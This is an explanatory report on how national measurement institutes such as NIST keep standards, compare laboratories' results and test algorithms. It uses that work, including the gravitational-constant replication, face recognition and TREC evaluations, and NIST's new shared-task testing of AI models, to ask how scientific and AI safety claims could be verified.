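# National measurement institutes such as NIST as a model for verifying scientific and technical claims

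## What national measurement institutes do

A national measurement institute is the public laboratory that keeps a country's measurement standards. These are the references for units such as the kilogram, the volt and the second, and everyone else can check their instruments against them. The best known institute is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) from 1901 to 1988. Its counterparts include Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) and France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE). These institutes also test products, publish data and advise the committees that write technical standards. They have little power to compel anyone, but manufacturers, regulators and courts rely on their results every day. For this reason, people who want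 an institution to check research findings or evaluate AI systems often cite NIST as a model.

### Why Congress founded a bureau of standards

The United States was late to create a national measurement institute. It had kept an office of weights and measures since the 1830s, when the Swiss engineer Ferdinand Rudolph Hassler made the country's first accurate standards, but those standards had no legal force. According to NIST, some people did not want the federal government to dictate to private firms about standards or anything else. At the end of the century the office, which was part of the Treasury, still had only about a dozen people.

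The growth of the electrical industry increased political support for a national standards bureau in the United States. The new electrical companies needed measuring instruments, had to send them abroad for calibration, and often ended up in litigation because no agreed standards existed. Germany had opened its Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the forerunner of PTB, in 1887, and Britain created NPL in 1899. That year Treasury Secretary Lyman Gage brought Samuel Stratton, a physicist from the University of Chicago, to Washington to write a report on the need for an American bureau. Leading scientists and industrialists backed the plan, and Congress passed it on March 3, 1901. NIST now describes the problem Congress meant to fix as a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that held back American industry against its British and German rivals.

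The firms that the Bureau would measure were among those who asked for it. They wanted somebody to settle disputes about quantities, not to supervise them. The old dislike of federal imposition probably helped keep the Bureau out of regulation.

The work of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, expanded quickly. By 1950, according to NIST's *The National Bureau of Standards at Mid-Century*, the Bureau had become something like a corporate laboratory for the whole nation, with projects on radio waves, the corrosion of buried gas pipelines and the calibration of master clinical thermometers. Congress renamed the Bureau NIST in 1988 to reflect a wider mandate that included developing technology and passing it to industry.

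### NIST and its peers today

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce. The president nominates its director, who is also an under secretary of commerce, and the Senate confirms the choice. The Senate confirmed the current director, the mechanical engineer Arvind Raman, on May 18, 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST is therefore not formally independent of the government of the day, so people's trust in it must rest on something else.

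*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts NIST's total budget for fiscal year 2026 at $1,847.1 million, including $663.2 million in earmarks, which Congress directs to outside projects through the agency. That leaves NIST $1,183.9 million, of which the laboratories get $843.9 million, slightly less than the year before. For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut the laboratories' funding to $729.2 million.

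Those six laboratories cover physical measurement, materials, engineering, information technology, communications and neutron research, mostly on two campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. Measurement was NIST's original job and is still its largest. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $332 million and 1,188 positions for core metrology and measurement services in 2026, compared with $56 million and 93 positions for artificial intelligence. It also proposes cutting $52.9 million from fundamental and applied metrology, the deepest cut to any laboratory programme.

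NIST long gave its size as about 3,400 employees and 2,700 visiting associates, but that was before heavy staff losses. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, found from federal personnel data that more than 700 people left during 2025 and that the workforce shrank by 17%. The 2026 appropriations table lists 2,729 positions. The director of the information technology laboratory, which tests algorithms and studies how to measure AI, told CyberScoop that it had 289 staff in January 2026 after losing about 89 in a year.

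Other countries' institutes share NIST's core task of maintaining measurement standards but differ in their structure and other duties. NPL, in Teddington, keeps Britain's primary standards and national time scale, and is a government-owned company. PTB, a German federal agency with sites in Braunschweig and Berlin, keeps the country's legal time. It also assesses the designs of instruments regulated by German law, such as electricity meters and traffic radar, so it is closer to enforcement than NIST usually is. LNE coordinates a French system in which several laboratories hold the national standards, and it tests and certifies products for paying clients. Anyone who proposes "a NIST for" a new field is therefore choosing one of several designs, often without realizing it.

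### Four jobs under one name

Much of the confusion about these institutes comes from the word "standard", which can mean a physical reference or a written document.

National measurement institutes were founded to keep physical references. NIST offers nearly 600 calibration services and sells more than 1,100 reference materials, according to Szakal's *NIST Strategy Overview* (2026). A reference material is a substance with certified properties that a laboratory can use to check its equipment. IFP, a Washington think tank that has argued for a charitable foundation to support NIST, gives the example of NISTmAb, an antibody with extremely well-understood properties. Drugs grown in living cells vary slightly from batch to batch, so their makers run NISTmAb through their instruments to find out whether a difference comes from the drug or the instrument. NIST also uses a three-story, million-pound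 stack of steel disks to calibrate the sensors that measure rocket thrust.

A documentary standard, by contrast, is a text that lays down how to make, label or test something. Private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and ASTM International write most of them, through committees of experts who often work for competing firms. Adoption is voluntary. IFP recounts that in the 1960s the Soviet Union pressed an ISO committee to adopt a Soviet design for shipping containers. To avoid a fight, the committee published several designs. Nobody wanted the Soviet one, and the committee later dropped it. NIST's staff take part in such committees, coordinate the government's positions and sometimes supply a first draft. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026) describe a pilot project that gives formal standards bodies "zero drafts" on AI. The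 exceptions are cryptography and computer security, where NIST itself writes standards for federal agencies.

Testing means putting a product or system through a procedure and reporting what happened, without deciding whether it may be sold. In the early 1950s, for example, the Bureau tested an additive that was supposed to lengthen the life of car batteries and found that it did not work. NIST now tests face recognition software.

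Whoever enforces the rules decides whether something meets them, whether that is a drug regulator, a state inspector of weights and measures, or a court. NIST has for years called itself a "non-regulatory federal agency", which is accurate with minor exceptions. Its engineers made 30 recommendations after investigating the collapse of the World Trade Center, but others had to change the building codes.

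### The vocabulary of measurement

A thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator is enough to explain the basic terms used below. Suppose the vaccine must stay between 2 and 8 °C.

*Metrology* is the science of measurement. It includes, for example, physicists' work on how to reproduce the temperature scale in a laboratory. *Calibration* compares an instrument with a reference whose value is known more accurately, as when a technician places a refrigerator's thermometer in a bath held at 5.00 °C and records that it reads 5.12 °C. *Measurement uncertainty* is the range within which the true value is thought to lie, at a stated level of confidence. A pharmacist might report a temperature of 5.0 °C ± 0.2 °C at 95% confidence.

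*Traceability* is an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with its own uncertainty, that links a measurement to a recognised reference. The pharmacist's thermometer has it if a commercial laboratory calibrated it against an instrument that NIST had calibrated in turn. The uncertainties add up along the chain. If the errors are independent, the combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares:

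u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

As an illustration, the uncertainty might be 0.002 °C at NIST, 0.03 °C at the commercial laboratory and 0.1 °C in the pharmacy. The combined uncertainty is then about 0.104 °C, and doubling it gives the usual 95% range of roughly plus or minus 0.2 °C. Nearly all of that comes from the pharmacy, so a tenfold increase in NIST's uncertainty would barely change the total. The pharmacist benefits from NIST by sharing a reference with the vaccine's manufacturer, so that "8 degrees" means the same in both places.

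*Conformity assessment* means showing, by testing, inspection or certification, that something meets stated requirements, as when an inspector checks the refrigerator's records against the 2-to-8 °C rule. Uncertainty matters here too, because a reading of 7.9 °C, plus or minus 0.2 °C, does not establish that the vaccine stayed below 8 °C. *Accreditation* is a formal finding that testers are competent to carry out particular tests. For example, an accreditation body examines the commercial laboratory and approves it to calibrate thermometers over a given range.

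### How a body without powers gets its way

NIST's work becomes binding when governments or buyers adopt it. State governments write its Handbook 44, a set of technical requirements for scales, fuel pumps and other commercial measuring devices, into law, and state inspectors enforce it. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance in 2014, and in 2017 a presidential order made it compulsory for federal agencies. Some private buyers require calibration traceable to NIST in their purchase contracts.

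Courts can be strict about traceability to NIST. In *City of Seattle v. Clark-Munoz* (2004), the Washington Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of breath-alcohol results from drunk-driving cases because the state had not shown that the thermometers in its machines were traceable to NIST, as its own rules required. NIST had no part in the dispute. The state toxicologist had put the traceability requirement in a regulation.

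Because a non-regulatory measurement institute does not decide who gets punished, its staff have less reason to bias a result and firms have less reason to hide things from them. But once a regulator has cited one of the institute's methods, a company that dislikes the method cannot simply ignore it and has a strong reason to pressure the institute. The institute's results, however careful, also have no effect unless a regulator, court or buyer uses them.

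### Four kinds of claim

The work needed to check a claim depends heavily on the kind of claim, but proposals to copy NIST tend to treat "verification" as one activity.

When one laboratory reports that a steel block is 100.0002 millimetres long, another can measure the same block and compare results. The comparison works because the block's length stays nearly the same and both laboratories can trace their instruments to the same metre. If the results differ by more than their uncertainties allow, somebody has made a mistake, and the laboratories can look for it.

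Testing a product's performance requires a more elaborate procedure. To test whether an additive lengthens battery life, a laboratory must choose the batteries, treat some and leave others untreated, and decide in advance how to charge them and what counts as failure. The result holds for that procedure, but whether it also holds in a customer's car is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Manufacturers can exploit differences between the test and ordinary use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions for its duration.

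Research findings are even harder to verify, because they are usually meant to apply to more cases than anyone has examined. For example, a study may report that a teaching method improves reading for children in general. Checking this requires *replication*, which means repeating the study with new data. If the second team finds no effect, the first result may have been luck, the second team may have taught the method badly, or the method may work only in some schools. No institute has a reference sample of the true effect that could show which explanation is right.

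A claim that a system is safe is a claim about what will not happen, under conditions that nobody can list in full. Testing such a claim takes many trials even in the simple case where the system fails with a fixed probability p on each use. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p of about 3/n, so a tester who wants 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. Those trials must also resemble real use, and the system must not change afterwards. Both conditions are doubtful for AI, and IFP describes the science of measuring AI and its safety as still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its practitioners do not yet agree on basic concepts and methods.

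NIST works on technical claims about AI through a testing centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute. The centre was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to NIST, the centre's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security.

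The rest of this report is about which features of a national measurement institute lead people to trust its results, and which of them could also be used to verify a research finding or the safety of a system. These features may include a shared physical reference, a procedure fixed in advance, a tester with no stake in the result, a published uncertainty, and rival laboratories that can catch mistakes. An impartial tester is conceivable in any field, but some fields can't have a shared physical reference, and much of the institutes' authority developed from having one.

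## How laboratories show that their measurements agree

A shared physical reference makes it possible to compare two laboratories' results, but someone still has to compare them. When PTB certifies the mass of a steel weight, an American buyer cannot tell from the certificate whether the figure is right. To address this, the institutes link every measurement to a reference, list the possible sources of error, and measure the same objects as their counterparts abroad.

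### References, calibrations and uncertainty budgets

A laboratory can check its own work with a reference material. Suppose a food laboratory that tests milk powder for lead buys a jar of powder that an institute has certified to contain 0.500 milligrams of lead per kilogram, with a standard uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.005. The laboratory tests this powder as it would a customer's sample and gets 0.530, with a standard uncertainty of 0.010. The two uncertainties combine to √(0.005² + 0.010²), or about 0.011. The difference of 0.030 is nearly three times that, so the laboratory's results are probably too high.

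The institute tests jars from across the batch for differences, checks that the lead content stays the same in storage, and if possible measures the lead by two methods with different weaknesses. Even then, the jar only shows whether a laboratory measures similar samples correctly. A laboratory that gets the right answer for milk powder may get the wrong one for chocolate if something in the chocolate interferes with the measurement.

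For quantities such as mass or voltage, laboratories rely on a calibration chain like the one behind the pharmacist's thermometer. The chain ends at a national institute that produces the unit from its definition. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics. An institute can use that value to determine a mass with a Kibble balance, which holds up a weight with a measured electromagnetic force. There is no higher-level laboratory to calibrate the institute's Kibble balance, so the institute has to compare its results with those of other national institutes. In July 2026, for example, NIST published the first international comparison of three tabletop Kibble balances, for weights from 1 milligram to 10 grams.

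Every laboratory in the chain also draws up an *uncertainty budget*, a list of the effects that could have shifted its result, with an estimated size for each. The common rules come from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, known as the GUM. Some entries come from the scatter of repeated readings (the GUM calls these Type A). Others come from anything else the laboratory knows, such as a calibration certificate or the physics of the instrument (Type B). If the laboratory calculates a result y from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, it multiplies the uncertainty of each input by a sensitivity c, the amount by which y changes when that input changes by one unit. For independent inputs, the rule is:

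u²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + c₂²u²(x₂) + …

If two inputs share a source of error, the laboratory must add 2c₁c₂u(x₁,x₂) to the sum of squares, where u(x₁,x₂) is the covariance of the inputs. *Atmospheric Newtonian noise in torsion-balance measurements of the gravitational constant G* (Mohanta and Shikano, 2026) applies this rule to experiments that calculate the strength of gravity from a measured twisting force and a factor for the shape and position of the masses. A change in room temperature could affect both, and then the sum of squares alone would be wrong.

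*A Measurement of Newton's Gravitational Constant* contains an uncertainty budget from a team that measured the pull of gravity on small test masses by weighing them. The statistical uncertainty was 16.3 parts per million (ppm) and the systematic uncertainty 8.1 ppm, which gives a total of √(16.3² + 8.1²), or about 18.2 ppm. The two largest entries were the scatter of the weighings, at 11.6 ppm, and substances sticking to the surfaces of the test masses, at 10.3 ppm.

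An uncertainty budget includes only the effects somebody has thought of. Taking more readings doesn't make up for the omissions, because averaging n independent readings divides their random scatter by √n but does not reduce an error that is the same in every reading. To find such an error, a laboratory usually needs to compare its result with one that other people obtained using other equipment.

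### The 1999 arrangement among national institutes

The institutes organise these comparisons under a mutual recognition arrangement, the CIPM MRA. The CIPM is the International Committee for Weights and Measures, which supervises the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed the arrangement in 1999, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, published by the Japanese research institute AIST. By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states of the Metre Convention, the treaty that created the BIPM, as well as 39 associates and four international organisations.

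The signatories to CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) accept each other's national standards and calibration certificates, so an exporter with a certificate from PTB need not pay NIST to repeat the work. The document is a technical agreement between laboratory directors, not a treaty, and has no legal force. It does not necessarily bind regulators in the same countries, and each institute alone is responsible for its measurements. Disputes go to the technical committees and, if those cannot settle them, to CIPM.

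An institute that wants recognition must take part in comparisons, run a quality system and submit its claims to its peers. It might claim that it can calibrate one-kilogram weights to within a certain uncertainty. According to BIPM, experts from the institute's regional organisation review the claim and pass it to a joint committee for approval. The claim then appears in a public database, the KCDB, beside the comparisons that support it. The Spanish metrology journal e-medida at one point counted 898 key comparisons, 421 supplementary ones and almost 24,000 approved capabilities there. The database can lag behind laboratories' current capabilities. In 2012, NIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement* warned customers that some uncertainties in NIST's own catalogue were smaller than the approved ones.

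*Key comparisons* are the core of the system. Technical committees choose the quantities to compare, and one institute, the pilot, coordinates each comparison. In the simplest design, the pilot sends a stable object, the travelling standard, to each participant in turn. Each laboratory measures the object independently and sends the pilot its result and uncertainty.

*Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002), written for BIPM, sets out rules for the next stage that make it hard to adjust a result to fit the others. If a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors but does not reveal how far off the result is, or in which direction. If the laboratory finds no such error, the result stands. The pilot then circulates a draft with everyone's name and figures. After that, nobody may change or withdraw a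 result unless all participants agree and the travelling standard, or something else, has clearly failed. A national institute can therefore end up with a bad result under its own name in a public database, which gives outsiders good reason to believe the good results. None of these rules depends on the object being physical, so other fields could copy them more easily than they could copy a measurement standard such as the kilogram.

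### A comparison with three laboratories

*The evaluation of key comparison data* (Cox, 2002) set out what became a standard way of analysing the results. For example, laboratories A, B and C might measure the same steel block and report 10.012, 10.016 and 10.030 millimetres, with standard uncertainties of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.004 millimetres.

The pilot needs a reference value, and normally takes the weighted mean of the results, with each laboratory's weight equal to one over the square of its uncertainty:

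y = (x₁/u₁² + x₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

u(y) = 1 / √(1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

C's uncertainty is twice that of the others, so its result counts a quarter as much. The mean is (4 × 10.012 + 4 × 10.016 + 10.030) / 9, or about 10.0158, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0013.

This mean is useful only if the results are consistent with each other. To check, the pilot divides each laboratory's distance from the mean by its uncertainty, squares the answers and adds them up:

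χ² = (x₁ − y)²/u₁² + (x₂ − y)²/u₂² + …

A contributes 3.6 to χ², B almost nothing and C 12.6, for a total of about 16.2. Three laboratories give two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of results. If all the uncertainties were correct, χ² would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time, and 16.2 about three times in 10,000, so the comparison fails the test.

To see who is responsible, the pilot calculates each laboratory's *degree of equivalence*. This is a pair of numbers, the laboratory's deviation from the reference value and the 95% uncertainty of that deviation:

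dᵢ = xᵢ − y

U(dᵢ) = 2√(uᵢ² − u²(y))

The minus sign appears under the root because each laboratory's result is also part of the mean, so the two are positively correlated. The *Eₙ score*, |dᵢ| / U(dᵢ), is the size of the deviation divided by its uncertainty, and a score above 1 counts as a discrepancy.

| Laboratory | Result (mm) | Standard uncertainty | Deviation dᵢ | U(dᵢ) | Eₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
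| A | 10.012 | 0.002 | −0.0038 | 0.0030 | 1.3 |
| B | 10.016 | 0.002 | +0.0002 | 0.0030 | 0.1 |
| C | 10.030 | 0.004 | +0.0142 | 0.0075 | 1.9 |

C's score is about 1.9, but A's score also exceeds 1 because C's result pulls the mean away from A's. Cox (2007), in *The evaluation of key comparison data*, addressed this problem by finding the largest group of laboratories whose results are consistent. Without C, the mean falls to 10.014 and χ² to 2.0, well below the limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. A's score drops to 0.7, while C's score against the new mean is still 1.9, so C's result is inconsistent with the other two.

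The pilot's next step is partly a matter of judgment. Under the guidelines of Bich and colleagues, it can discuss the problem with the laboratory before the draft goes out, and the laboratory may correct its result or withdraw. If neither happens, the pilot can base the reference value on the median, here about 10.016, which a single outlier hardly affects. Metrologists disagreed about these choices from the start. The minutes of a 2002 committee meeting at BIPM record a long debate in which a NIST scientist, Dr Filliben, strongly opposed the weighted mean. The committee also heard that the document was only guidance.

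### Where the statistics fail

These tests cannot detect errors that all the laboratories share. If A, B and C had all used a procedure that added 0.010 millimetres, the mean would rise by the same amount, and the deviations and χ² would not change. The CIPM accepts this limit and describes the reference value as usually a good approximation to the true unit, but not necessarily the best one.

A different method can expose an error that more laboratories using the same method would repeat. Many measurements of the gravitational constant, for example, depend on the twisting of a thin fibre, and real fibres are not perfectly elastic. Gundlach and Merkowitz (2000), in *Measurement of Newton's Constant Using a Torsion Balance with Angular Acceleration Feedback*, noted that this may have biased several earlier results. They put their apparatus on a turntable and varied its speed so that the fibre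 hardly twisted.

Laboratories can also understate their uncertainties, which gives their results more weight in the weighted mean. If C had claimed an uncertainty of 0.001 for the same result, it would have pulled the reference value most of the way towards its own, to 10.0247. A, B and C would then all have failed, with scores of 3.5, 2.4 and 4.6. If C had claimed 0.008 instead, χ² would have been 5.9, C would have scored 0.98, and every laboratory would have passed, even though C's block measurement would have been no better. A good Eₙ score therefore shows that a laboratory's uncertainty is believable but doesn't show that its measurement is accurate. A laboratory that inflates its uncertainties to be safe may lose customers, who can see them in the database.

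When the results scatter too widely and nobody knows why, statisticians can add an extra uncertainty to every result, which metrologists call "dark uncertainty". BIPM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), guidance for comparisons in chemistry, includes methods of this type. One common formula would add an uncertainty of 0.0065 millimetres to each of the three laboratories' results, more than any of them declared. The reference value would become 10.0186 and its standard uncertainty would triple to 0.0041. This describes the disagreement fairly, but if only C made a mistake, it treats A's and B's results as much less precise than they are.

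The calculation also assumes that everyone is measuring the same thing, which Cox (2007) called "a single stipulated property". The length of a block meets this condition fairly well, but the hardness of steel meets it only if the laboratories agree on the shape of the point they press into the metal and the force they use. Two laboratories with different points can both work perfectly and still get different numbers. Metrologists solve this by writing the procedure into the definition, so that the results agree, but only on hardness as measured by that procedure. A definition that everyone accepts is harder to find for the strength of DNA evidence or an AI model's ability to reason.

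### The disagreement over the gravitational constant

Metrologists have struggled for decades to agree on the value of the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of the attraction between any two masses. G is clearly defined but hard to measure, because gravity between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is extremely weak, and nobody can shield an experiment from the pull of everything else nearby.

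CODATA, an international committee, recommends values for the constants of physics. Its value for the gravitational constant, G, is (6.67430 ± 0.00015) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², a standard uncertainty of 22 ppm. The latest adjustment, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), draws on 16 measurements that do not agree. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculated a χ² of 195.7 for them on 15 degrees of freedom, where the 5% limit is 25.0. CODATA multiplies all the uncertainties by 3.9 so that every result lies within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value.

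*Activities of Working Group 13 "Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G"* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2025) reports that measured values of G spread over about 100 ppm, while the best stated uncertainties are 12 ppm. It finds no link between the method and the result, so no single technique seems to be at fault. Mohanta and Shikano concluded that the changing gravitational pull of the air outside the apparatus is too small to explain the scatter.

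BIPM's results were among the most puzzling. Its team measured 6.67559 in 2001. According to *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant*, the team then rebuilt or replaced most of the apparatus and got 6.67554. The two results agreed closely, but the later one was nearly eight of its own standard uncertainties above the value CODATA now recommends. Either BIPM was right and most other laboratories were wrong, or something in its design or methods had caused the same error both times.

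NIST set out to find which. BIPM sent its apparatus to Maryland in 2016, and a team led by the physicist Stephan Schlamminger repeated the experiment. Four heavy cylinders on a carousel attract four lighter ones on a disk that hangs from a thin metal strip. In "free" mode, the strip twists and the team measures the angle. In "servo" mode, a voltage holds the disk still, and the team calculates the force of gravity from the voltage. Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the team also replaced the disk, rewrote the control software and ran the experiment with sapphire masses as well as copper ones.

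Schlamminger worried about what he calls "intellectual phase locking". He told Lea (2026), in *One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics*, that researchers tend to stop looking for errors once their result matches the one they expect. A colleague, Patrick Abbott, therefore altered the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret amount and sealed the number in an envelope. Without that number, the team could check whether its data were consistent but could not calculate G.

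According to NIST, Schlamminger was about to open the envelope in 2022 when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he postponed the opening. Because of the blinding, he could not know whether the correction would move his result towards BIPM's or away from it. He opened the envelope at a conference on July 11, 2024.

*Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) reports a value of 6.67387, with a standard uncertainty of 0.00038, or 57 ppm. This is about 0.025% below BIPM's value. If the two errors were independent, the Eₙ score for the difference would be 0.00167 / (2√(0.00038² + 0.00016²)), or about 2.0, so the replication failed. NIST's result therefore casts doubt on BIPM's but is compatible with CODATA's recommended value, against which the score is only about 0.5.

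The envelope could protect only decisions made before it was opened. Rothleitner and Schlamminger give the preliminary uncertainty from the 2024 conference as 24.1 ppm, less than half the final figure. The abstract on NIST's website still gives a different result, 6.67366 ± 0.00020, presumably from an earlier draft. The team, quoted in Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* (2026), explains that its total uncertainty is larger than BIPM's because it included the dark uncertainty implied by the scatter among its own datasets.

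That scatter was large. The four values Kumar lists are 6.67364 (servo) and 6.67402 (free) for copper, and 6.67264 and 6.67364 for sapphire. They span about 200 ppm, and χ² is 25.0 on three degrees of freedom, against a limit of 7.8. NIST overstated the agreement when it described the copper and sapphire results as "virtually identical" in its announcement. The team's measurements with one apparatus did not agree within their original uncertainties, so the wider final uncertainty seems justified, even though the team chose it after seeing the result.

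The work did uncover an error that nobody had included in an uncertainty budget before. A slight temperature difference across the vacuum chamber makes the remaining gas push on the apparatus. Schlamminger told The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade* that BIPM's team had not allowed for this effect, but that it probably does not account for the whole gap. NIST's figures support this, since the force there was equivalent to about 45 ppm of the copper signal and the gap is about 250 ppm. New physics is an even less likely explanation. Ian Robinson of NPL, who was not on the team, told Hunt in *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G* that small undiscovered effects were much more likely to have biased some of the results.

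Kumar found a clue in the sapphire runs. Free mode gave a larger twisting force than servo mode in all four pairs of measurements, by about 1.9 piconewton metres each time. Sapphire is less dense than copper and produces less than half the signal, so a constant error of this size would shift G by about 61 ppm for copper and 137 ppm for sapphire. The measured differences were 57 and 150 ppm. A calibration error proportional to the signal would have shifted G equally for both materials, which fits the data much worse. Kumar assumed that the errors in the four pairs were independent, which they may not be, and the analysis cannot show which mode is wrong. But it suggests that researchers could learn more about the cause by moving the masses closer together or further apart and checking whether the difference in G between the modes shrinks as the pull of gravity grows.

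## How NIST tests and selects algorithms

Laboratories can check their scales against the same kilogram, but NIST cannot supply a similar reference for a correct search result or an unbreakable cipher, so it uses two other procedures for software. To compare systems that recognise faces or find documents, it runs a *shared task*, in which every system is given the same test and the developers cannot see the answers. To choose a cipher, it publishes every detail of the candidates and invites anyone to try to break them.

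### Face recognition

NIST has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000, and since 2017 it has accepted submissions year-round. Developers send a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers. The photographs come from government files, such as visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots. They are *sequestered data*, which the developers never see, so no company can train its software on the test or leave out the difficult pictures.

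The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the user chooses a threshold T above which a pair counts as a match. This allows two kinds of error, the *false match rate* (FMR) and the *false non-match rate* (FNMR):

FMR(T) = pairs of different people scoring T or more / all pairs of different people

FNMR(T) = pairs of the same person scoring below T / all pairs of the same person

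Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a developer could make either rate look excellent by ignoring the other. NIST therefore fixes the false match rate, often at one in a million, and compares the false non-match rates. By 2025 the leading algorithms had a false non-match rate of roughly 0.2% at that level when they compared visa photographs with pictures taken at the border. An airport gate with this accuracy would wrongly stop about 20 of every 10,000 honest travellers. The one-in-a-million rate applies to strangers paired by the tester, and a real impostor would have a better chance of being matched because he would look for the passport of someone similar.

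Searching a database is harder than checking one passport. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N people is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and a database of a million people, that is 63%. Police searches therefore need a much higher threshold for declaring a match, or an officer who checks a list of candidates. The software has clearly become much more accurate, although the tests that show this were not identical. In 2018 NIST found that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large mugshot collection, compared with 4% in 2014. NEC, a Japanese company, reported in 2025 that NIST had measured an error rate of 0.07% for its software on a database of 12 million people.

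Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. Women also had more false matches than men. The differences in false non-matches were much smaller. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches.

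Differences in false match rates between groups matter in practice because a buyer normally sets one threshold for everyone. If the overall false match rate at that threshold is one in a million but the rate for one group is 100 times higher, that group's rate is one in 10,000.

A weakness of the study was that companies could decline to take part. Amazon, whose face recognition service had attracted some of the strongest criticism, declined, saying that the service ran in the cloud and did not suit NIST's test.

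Since 2019 NIST has published error rates by sex, age and region of birth for the algorithms that developers submit, so buyers can compare them. The differences between groups have shrunk for some products but have not disappeared. In Britain, NPL tested the software that police used to search their national database of custody photographs. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that, at one low threshold, NPL had measured false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. NPL had no say in which threshold the police used. Police chiefs had raised it after learning of the problem, but reversed the decision when forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

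### Text retrieval

Since 1992, NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a shared task that tests systems for searching large collections of text. It started TREC with the US defence research agency DARPA. Whether a document answers a question is a matter of opinion, unlike whether two photographs show the same person.

In TREC, unlike in face recognition testing, teams run their own systems. NIST gives every team the same documents and questions, and the teams send back ranked lists, typically of up to 1,000 documents per question. NIST then merges the top documents from the lists into a pool, and its assessors read them and mark each as relevant or not. The teams can see all the documents, but nobody can leak the relevance judgments to them in advance, because the assessors make those judgments after the lists are in.

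One common score is average precision. Suppose that a question has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, third and sixth. At each of these positions, precision is the share of documents so far that are relevant, so the score is:

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72

A system that put all three at the top would score 1.

TREC's ranking of systems depends little on which assessor judges the documents. Ellen Voorhees, a computer scientist at NIST, tested this in the late 1990s by giving the same documents to additional assessors. Any two assessors agreed on less than half of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. But when Voorhees rescored the systems using different assessors' judgments, their order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. TREC can therefore show fairly reliably that one system is better than another, even though a score of 0.72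 has no meaning outside the test. Metrologists accept a similar limit when they define the hardness of steel by the procedure for measuring it.

Pooling can underrate new kinds of search engines. TREC treats a document that no team ranked highly as irrelevant, because nobody has read it. A new engine later tested on the same collection may therefore lose points for finding good documents that all the earlier systems missed.

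TREC is also one of the few such programmes with an estimate of its economic value. RTI International, a research institute that NIST hired, calculated in 2010 that each dollar NIST and its partners spent on TREC had brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. It also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search from 1999 to 2009. The first estimate depends largely on researchers' guesses about what they would have done without TREC, and the second is even more speculative, since search companies were running huge tests of their own. But building a test collection is expensive, so dozens of teams plausibly saved money by sharing one.

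### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST extended the shared task to general AI models. The road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) describes two kinds of participant (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot get, with a meaningful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in the order they arrive. The data stay secret, but NIST publishes a leaderboard that names each model, dataset, task and metric, and gives the scores with their uncertainty.

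Both sides have a reason to join. A hospital, for example, could learn which model reads its scans best without releasing them, and a developer gets a comparison that rivals cannot dismiss as marketing. Keeping the data hidden also addresses a serious problem with public AI tests, whose questions often end up in the text that developers use to train their models.

The programme is small so far. It opened with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated system, but has set no dates.

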